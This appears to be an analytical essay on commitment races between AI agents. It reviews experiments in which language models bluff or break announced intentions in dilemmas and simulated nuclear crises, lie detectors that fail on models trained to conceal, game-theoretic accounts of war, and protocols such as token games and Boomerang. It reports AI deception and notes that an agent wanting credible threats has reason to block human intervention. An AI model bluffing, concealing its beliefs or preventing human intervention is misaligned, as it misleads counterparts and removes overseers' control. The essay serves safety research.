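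A rival can't assume that an agent will be as honest in one game as it was in another. Claude broke its announcements most often in the Volunteer's Dilemma, which resembles Chicken in that someone must make a sacrifice or everyone loses. In the same game, GPT-5.2 broke 10 per cent of its announcements in the first round and at least 33 per cent by the fifth, perhaps because it had learned that others would volunteer.

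The optimistic argument assumes that rational agents ignore claims that others can make without giving anything up. The results for mixed groups count against it. Some models treated announcements as binding and others treated them as cheap talk, which produced payoff gaps from the first round to the last. Some of the models did not learn to ignore the announcements in ten rounds.

### How well models detect lies

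Cooney and colleagues tested four lie detectors on 31 models that they had instructed to lie and 13 that they had trained to conceal something. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies and the share of honest statements that a detector classifies correctly, so guessing scores 0.5. The detectors' median scores were between 0.81 and 0.85 on the models instructed to lie. On the trained models, scores fell to between 0.50 and 0.65 for the three detectors that use a model's internal activity or its word probabilities. The fourth detector, which reads the model's written reasoning, scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected models whose reasoning revealed what they believed.

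A developer that wants its agent to bluff would probably train it to do so, so the lower scores are more relevant. Cooney and colleagues also corrected a discrepancy in how one earlier detector's code set the threshold. The detector had appeared to catch at least 96 per cent of lies while flagging 1 per cent of honest statements, but after the correction it caught 73.2 per cent.

An error of that size would change B's reply. Suppose 20 of every 100 agents that claim to be bound really are, and B believes any claim the detector doesn't flag. If the detector catches 96 per cent of lies, 86 per cent of unflagged claims are true and B should concede. If it catches 73.2 per cent, only 48 per cent are true and B should hold out. An agent that relied on the 96 per cent figure would keep conceding to bluffers and rewarding rivals for binding themselves.

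Other results are more encouraging for detection. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) finds that models producing persuasive falsehoods still report low belief in them when asked. A detector based on this signal needs no access to the model's internals and reached scores of up to 0.99 for lies the researchers induced and 0.89 for lies that emerged without such prompting. The detector is less certain to work in a commitment race, because a developer could train its agent to report high confidence in its bluffs.

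Models do much worse when they judge from conversation alone. In *WOLF* (Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, 2025), language models played Werewolf, a party game in which a hidden minority deceives the rest, and rated each other's honesty after every statement. Their ratings were right 52 per cent of the time. Average suspicion of each role lay between 48 and 61 per cent, even though speakers had labelled about 69 per cent of their own statements deceptive. This looks like underconfidence. The evidence is weak because accuracy was measured against the speakers' own labels, and because the paper gives the number of statements as 7,320 in one place and 324 in another.

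A model's instructions can also affect how trusting it is. In *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (2026), models separated truth from lies with 54.6 per cent accuracy overall. They judged between 32 and 88 per cent of statements to be true, depending on which psychological theory of deception the researchers supplied, but their accuracy stayed between 51 and 59 per cent. Two agents built on the same model with different instructions could therefore respond very differently to the same claim of commitment. One might give way to most bluffers and the other might defy most agents that are really bound, even if neither were better at telling them apart.

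These studies show that some checks are much weaker than they first appear, and that a model can become more or less willing to believe a speaker without any new evidence about that speaker. They don't support a general claim that AI agents trust their checks too much.

### Bluffing in simulated crises

Payne's simulated nuclear crises come closest to a contest of threats. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, all since replaced by stronger models, played 21 games as leaders of rival states. In each turn, both models forecast the other's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Each could see its rival's last five announcements and actions. GPT-5.2 acted roughly as announced in 75 per cent of turns, Claude in 72 per cent and Gemini in 50 per cent.

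Such averages poorly predicted behavior when it mattered. Claude matched its announcements 84 per cent of the time at low levels of conflict, but 70 per cent of its mid-level actions were more aggressive than it had announced. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* had already argued that if stakes rise over time, most agents prefer to be honest while the stakes are low, so early honesty reveals little. A reader replied that if everyone knew this, fewer agents would be honest early on, and early honesty would become informative again. But Claude's opponents didn't adapt to its pattern, although it was visible in the record.

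The models' forecasts were usually reasonable but occasionally badly wrong. On a scale that runs up to 1,000, Claude's forecasts came within 50 points of the rival's action in 66 per cent of cases, GPT-5.2's in 59 per cent and Gemini's in 51 per cent. Each model underestimated its rival by 200 points or more in 6 to 11 per cent of cases. In one game with a deadline, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2 habitually did less than it threatened, and predicted a conventional attack. GPT-5.2 instead chose a nuclear campaign, which the simulation's rule for random accidents then turned into all-out war. GPT-5.2 started one other all-out war, also because of this rule and not by choice.

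Gemini mistakenly took its rival's past bluffs as a sign that the rival would bluff again, which resembles trusting a negative result too much. However, the error rates measure how far the forecasts missed, not whether the models were more confident than their record justified.

Threats rarely made anyone back down. Rivals de-escalated after only 25 per cent of the 268 nuclear-level actions, and no model chose any of the eight concessions available. Payne also suggests that a conflict can speed up when the two sides believe each other's threats, citing a game in which two copies of Claude with high credibility reached nuclear use by the fourth turn. But each model played only one game against itself, and two copies of GPT-5.2 with equally high credibility played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling.

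None of these studies tests agents that can bind themselves. Every model in Payne's crises could change course each turn, and the announcements in both of Shi and colleagues' experiments carried no penalty. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) includes a game with the same order of payoffs as Chicken, but its messages are also non-binding. A direct test would give some agents a device that removes the option of conceding, let others pretend to have one, and give rivals a check of known accuracy for telling them apart. It could measure whether agents concede when the odds favor conceding, and whether a better check makes them hurry to bind themselves.

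## What is lost when no commitment is believed

An agent that cannot tell real threats from fake ones usually cannot tell real promises from fake ones either. If agents ignore every claim they cannot check, they avoid some extortion but also lose every deal that depends on trusting an unverifiable promise. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* calls credible commitment "dual-use" because the same ability supports both cooperation and threats.

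The same disbelief that prevents extortion can also prevent honest trade. Ransomware criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment for restoring them, so their extortion depends on a promise. If the files are worth 10 to the victim and the ransom is 4, the victim should pay only if it thinks the criminals are more than 40 per cent likely to restore the files. Disbelief therefore protects victims. But a buyer makes the same calculation when an honest supplier asks for 4 in advance for goods worth 10. If the goods cost the supplier 2 to make and the buyer refuses because it doubts they will be delivered, the two lose a combined gain of 8.

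### The commitment problem in theories of war

Theories of war describe much larger losses. Fearon (1995) showed in *Rationalist explanations for war* that under very broad conditions two states can find a settlement that both prefer to a destructive war. If rational states fight anyway, something must prevent them from reaching that settlement or keeping to it.

One obstacle is that states know things about themselves that they have reason to misrepresent. In Fearon's model, a state can announce which interests it would fight for, but if it gives up nothing by doing so, its rival generally makes the same demand whatever the state says. The risk of war is then the same as if the state had said nothing. On 21 July 1914, for example, Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia could not tolerate military measures against Serbia. German leaders took little notice, because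 they knew Russia had a motive to say this whether or not it was true. Three days earlier, Germany's foreign secretary had predicted "some blustering" from St Petersburg.

The German leaders did what the optimistic argument says rational agents should do, and it contributed to a catastrophe. States that can't convince others with words may also turn to more dangerous signals. Fearon notes that mobilising troops can be convincing because it creates a real risk of war, which a less determined state would avoid. If agents find that claims which are easy to make are ignored, they may therefore act instead of talking.

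States can fail to keep the peace even when they know everything about each other. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but who both prefer peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to shoot. Meeting repeatedly doesn't help, because the one who is shot can't retaliate later.

Suppose two states are dividing 10, whichever attacks first wins 70 per cent of the time, and a war costs each side 1.5. Each can expect 0.7 × 10 − 1.5 = 5.5 from a surprise attack, so each will keep the peace only if it gets at least 5.5. No division of 10 gives both sides that much. If both could bind themselves not to attack, they could have 5 each without a war. Fearon thinks first-strike advantages are rarely this large, and that they more often make war more likely by leaving fewer settlements that both sides would keep.

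This limits the optimistic argument. If no commitment is believed, agents gain nothing by committing first, but they can still gain by striking first, and they can no longer make a credible promise that could have removed that incentive.

A shift in power creates a similar problem. Suppose A and B share an income of 10 a year, and a war would give the winner everything but permanently reduce the income to 8. B has a 70 per cent chance of winning a war today, but only a 30 per cent chance from next year. Fighting now gives B an average of 0.7 × 8 = 5.6 a year. If B waits, A could expect 5.6 a year from a war and would accept nothing less, so B could keep at most 4.4 a year. Even if A hands over the whole 10 this year, B does better by attacking now, provided it values next year's income at more than about 79 per cent of this year's.

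A and B would both prefer a permanent deal that gives A 4 and B 6 to a war now, which would bring A only 2.4. But next year A could get 5.6 by fighting, so B has no reason to believe that A will keep accepting 4. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) generalises the example. Bargaining breaks down when power shifts in one period by more than the bargaining surplus, which is what remains after each side receives as much as it could get by force.

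Powell also argues that the same problem explains wars over things that nobody can divide, such as a holy site. The two sides could avoid the losses of fighting by holding a lottery with the same odds as a war, but the loser might fight anyway. He compares this to arbitration, which helps only if the loser cannot ignore the ruling.

Mistrust is expensive even when it doesn't lead to war. If each side had to spend 1.5 a year on weapons to deter the other, they would have 7 left to share in peace, less than the 8 that would survive a war. Powell shows that states may then prefer to fight rather than keep paying for deterrence.

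These models concern states, but AI agents could face the same problem more severely. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* notes that software agents can be copied quickly and easily, so the balance of power between two groups of agents might shift much faster than the balance between two armies. Some useful promises also have to be made early. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues that certain mutually beneficial deals depend on the parties sharing their uncertainty about the future. For example, two developers who don't know which of them will pull ahead might both agree to share the gains, but the winner will regret the agreement. If neither believes the other would honour it, they cannot insure each other against losing.

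### Whether promises are easier to prove than threats

Disbelief would do less damage if agents mainly disbelieved threats. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* gives a reason to expect this, which is that partners in a deal, unlike the target of a threat, will help with verification. Human institutions also make deals easier to enforce than threats. For example, a kidnapper could hardly hire a lawyer to write an enforceable contract to kill the hostages if nobody pays.

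A target can gain by refusing to check, as the argument says, but this depends on what the target would otherwise do. In the game for dividing ten, suppose 10 of every 100 threateners are bound and the rest retreat when refused. A target that cannot check should hold out against all of them, for an average of 7.2. A perfect check would raise this only to 7.4, and the target would get 2 if threateners learned of the check and all bound themselves, so it should refuse to check.

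If a clash costs each side 92, however, a target that can't check whether a threatener is bound should concede to everyone and get 2. A perfect check lets it resist the 90 bluffers, which again raises its average to 7.4. Even if every threatener bound itself in response, the target would still get 2. So the asymmetry is weakest when a clash would be disastrous, because the target then wants to know whether it has to give in.

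The post's exception for simple automatic devices weakens the asymmetry further, because such devices suit destructive threats but may be unable to represent complex contracts. A device that retaliates when its sensors detect an attack needs only one rule, which others may be able to understand by inspecting it, whereas a contract to develop software together has to cover quality, delays and changes of plan. If agents can verify only simple mechanisms, they may learn to make threats believable before they can do the same for most promises. This exception matters a great deal for commitment races because Chicken requires only a very simple commitment.

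The exception doesn't entirely favour threats, because an automatic payment on delivery is also simple, and automatic threats can fail in ways that such a payment cannot. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", to guarantee nuclear retaliation if its leaders could no longer act, but hardly mentioned it to outsiders, which weakened it as a deterrent. Weather anomalies have nearly caused accidental nuclear launches. A human who can intervene makes such accidents less likely, but *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* warns that a commitment may be credible only to the extent that nobody can intervene. An agent that wants its threats to be believed therefore has a reason to prevent human intervention.

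The institution that verifies commitments could favour promises by refusing to certify extortion. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* suggests such a rule for a jointly built arbiter and expects most participants to benefit from it. But the arbiter would have to consider why an agent wants a promise certified, because extortion can rely on a promise that looks harmless, such as the ransomware gang's promise to restore some files.

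### Promises that others can check afterwards

Some researchers have tried to design commitments that reduce the harm from conflict without helping either side win. A safe Pareto improvement is an agreed change to how agents bargain that leaves nobody worse off, however the original bargaining would have ended. The agents don't need to agree on what is fair or predict who would have won.

In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) study improvements that rely on commitments others can verify afterwards by observing whether the agent kept its promise. In their main example, melting ice opens a seaway between two countries, and each can claim the disputed part by sending its navy or by making an announcement. This is a game of Chicken: if both send their navies, they fight a damaging war.

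The countries agree to play a "token game" first. Each secretly writes "navy" or "announcement" on a piece of paper, and they turn the papers over together. They have promised in advance to carry out whatever the result prescribes, using a public lottery where necessary:

| What the countries write | Ordinary dispute | Average under the token game |
|---|---|---|
| Both write "announcement" | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 |
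| First writes "navy", second "announcement" | 5, 0 | 5, 2 |
| Both write "navy" | −10, −10 | −4, −4 |

The extra value comes from outcomes that the countries would not normally reach. If both claim the whole seaway, one with its navy and the other by announcement, the one using its navy gets 8 and the other gets −1, because controlling all of the seaway is worth more than controlling part. If only the first country writes "navy", the lottery gives it 8 two times in three and −1 otherwise, so it averages 5 and the second country averages 2. If both write "navy", a coin toss decides between a real naval war and joint control.

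Every payoff in the token game is 0.6 times the original plus 2. (The paper prints −5.5 for two navies, but its formula gives −4.) This rescaling doesn't change which choice is better against any given opponent, so each country should write down whatever it would have done anyway. If both do, each is at least as well off in every case. They clash as often as before, but each clash does less damage.

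The promises are hard to keep, though. A country that loses the lottery is supposed to accept −1 while its rival claims the whole seaway. If the loser instead claims only the disputed part, its rival's overreach causes international outrage and the loser gets 10. The penalty for breaking the promise must therefore exceed 11, more than twice the 5 that a country could win in the original dispute.

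Feigned commitments would not defeat this scheme if breaking them brought such a penalty, either from a court or through the loss of a valued reputation. The penalty makes even an insincere promise worth keeping, so nobody has to inspect either country's intentions. Without the penalty, the scheme fails. Sauerberg and Oesterheld note that reputation or legal contracts could often provide enforcement, but both may fail in a first encounter between powerful AI systems, especially if the winner can escape punishment.

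The same enforcement could restart the race. Commitments to move first in a Stackelberg game can also be verified afterwards, so a court that enforces the token game could also enforce a promise to send the navy whatever happens. To avoid this, the court would have to accept agreements that both sides sign and reject commitments that one side makes alone.

### What these improvements can achieve

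Token games can help in only some conflicts. Sauerberg and Oesterheld work out exactly which ones for the case of two players and lotteries. An improvement always exists if every outcome the players might normally reach leaves room for both to gain. If two or more outcomes with different payoffs leave no such room, no improvement can preserve the original incentives.

The game for dividing ten is in the impossible group. Its payoffs of 5 and 5, 8 and 2, and 2 and 8 each add up to the full 10, so a token game would have to leave all three unchanged. The only rescaling that does so also leaves the clash at 0. The seaway example works because the countries have a valuable option they would otherwise not use.

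Finding an improvement can also be difficult. Sauerberg and Oesterheld consider three kinds of commitment:

- In disarmament, players promise not to take certain actions. Deciding whether any set of such promises would work is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method that stays reasonably fast for all large games. Checking one proposed set is as hard as deciding whether two networks have the same structure, which is probably easier.
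- With token games that allow lotteries, a computer can find out in polynomial time whether an improvement exists, so the work grows manageably with the size of the game. Without lotteries this holds for any fixed number of players.
- In default remapping, players reveal what they would have done and promise to do something else instead. If all players can do this credibly, an improvement exists whenever some outcome they might have reached could be better for one without being worse for another. If only one player can, deciding whether an improvement exists is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as the disarmament problem.

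Default remapping could help in the game of dividing ten. The agents might agree to take 2 each instead of 0 whenever both would have held out. But holding out would then never be worse than conceding, since it would bring 8 instead of 5 if the rival concedes, and both choices would bring 2 if the rival holds out. If both agents hold out for this reason, they get 2 each, less than the 3.2 they could expect without the agreement. The improvement is safe only if the agreement doesn't change what the agents would have done.

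Feigning is therefore a serious threat to default remapping. An agent can claim that it would have held out when it would really have conceded. Sauerberg and Oesterheld acknowledge that credibly revealing a default is a strong requirement, though it may be possible, for example, if everyone knows that a player intended to follow the recommendation of a forthcoming paper.

### The 2026 research agenda

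In April 2026 the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on worst-case risks from advanced AI, published DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*. It describes a race in which two AIs each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of a resource before either can verify what the other has done. An AI could instead make a demand that it would drop if the rival turned out to be bound. But the rival might exploit this by demanding more, so both may prefer to stay inflexible.

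One of the agenda's two proposals for making such a clash less harmful is simulated conflict, in which AIs that fail to reach a bargain accept the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. This resembles Powell's lottery and has the same weakness. If an AI loses the simulation but would still have a 30 per cent chance of winning a real war for a prize of 8, it can expect to gain 2.4 by breaking its promise and fighting. The scheme would fail if an AI only pretended to commit to the result and no one could enforce its promise.

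The other proposal is a surrogate goal. An agent builds a successor that also cares about something otherwise unimportant, such as keeping a worthless file, so that extortionists will threaten the file instead of something valuable. If a threat fails and the extortionist carries it out, only the file is lost. For this to work, extortionists must believe that the successor will give in to threats against the file as readily as it would to ordinary threats. If agents can fake surrogate goals freely, extortionists will keep threatening what the agent really values. DiGiovanni suggests that an agent could make up for some doubt by yielding more readily to threats against the surrogate, but this cannot help if nobody believes anything the agent reveals about its goals.

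Agents might also refuse an improvement that would benefit them all, for fear that accepting it would encourage others to demand more. The agenda therefore considers a condition called participation independence, under which an agent makes the same demands whether or not its rival joins the scheme. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) shows that, under certain assumptions about what players believe, each player prefers a program that guarantees it at least the lowest payoff it could get from any efficient outcome. In the game for dividing ten, that payoff is 2, the same as a player would get by conceding to a rival that holds out.

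Their result applies to agents that act through programs and can verify how a rival's program would have responded to different commitments. That is almost the opposite of a world where agents can fake anything. DiGiovanni lists the need to verify these responses among the open problems, and asks whether surrogate goals could avoid it, since a rival would only need to verify that the goal had changed.

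The Center thinks advanced AIs will probably adopt such improvements without outside help, but worries that hasty decisions could rule them out. For example, a developer might forbid its AI to change its values without human approval. If a war then killed the humans, the AI could not adopt a surrogate goal. The Center plans to test whether current models recommend irreversible commitments without considering safer alternatives.

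### The Boomerang protocol

The Boomerang protocol is designed to prevent clashes by requiring a waiting period before any commitment takes effect. Agents publish their commitments on a shared system, such as a blockchain or an international registry, which records the order in which they arrive. During the waiting period, an agent can withdraw its commitment. Before the period ends, the agent submits a final decision using a cryptographic code that hides the decision and prevents the agent from changing it. The agent reveals the decision once the period is over.

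An agent may make its final decision depend on another agent's only if the other's waiting period ends first. This gives the later agent a safe way to yield. In the protocol's version of Chicken, a driver who goes straight while the other swerves gets 10, the one who swerves gets −20, and a crash costs each driver 100. The waiting period is one minute:

1. One second into the game, Alice publishes a commitment to go straight. A second later Bob, who hasn't seen it, does the same.
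2. At 53 seconds, Bob submits a sealed decision to withdraw if Alice does not.
3. At 55 seconds, Alice submits a sealed decision to stay committed.
4. After both periods have ended, they reveal their decisions. Alice's commitment binds her and Bob's lapses, so Bob swerves.

Bob loses nothing by using the conditional decision. He gets 10 if Alice withdraws, the same as if he stayed committed regardless, and −20 instead of −100 if she doesn't. Staying committed regardless could benefit him only if Alice knew about it in time to withdraw, which the seal is meant to prevent. Alice should stay committed as long as she thinks Bob is less than about 27 per cent likely to go straight whatever she does.

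The drivers can also use the waiting period to find a better deal. Another rule lets Alice make her decision depend on a later commitment from Bob, if Bob allows it. Bob can then offer that, if Alice stops, he will also stop, admit publicly that she is braver, and pay her 1. Alice gets 11 instead of 10, and Bob gets −1 instead of −20.

Alice still wins by publishing first, but the protocol confines the race to the opening moment and makes a tie much less dangerous. In the game for dividing ten, each agent would do better with an even chance of publishing first than if no commitment were believed, as in any orderly sequence of commitments. But the protocol works only when there is time for the waiting period.

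A feigned commitment on the shared system would achieve little, because everyone can see what an agent has published and knows that it can withdraw until the period ends, when the system enforces whatever remains. Alice has no reason to believe Bob's mere statement that the sealed decision is unconditional, and if Bob proves it, the rules let her cancel Bob's commitment. Bob might get around this by publicly instructing a trusted agent to seal the decision and keep the code secret. The agent's reputation would then make Bob's statement believable, giving drivers a reason to race to hire such agents.

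Commitments made outside the protocol's system are a greater danger. If Bob can throw out a real steering wheel and prove it to Alice, he can ignore the waiting period. The protocol therefore works only if nearly everyone uses and trusts its system, and if outside commitments are hard to make or prove. Participants could penalise anyone who commits outside the system, but each would prefer to leave that burden to the others. Bob gains nothing by going around the system if rivals disbelieve every commitment made outside it. Making outside commitments effortless to fake would therefore help the protocol, as long as nobody could fake the system's own records.
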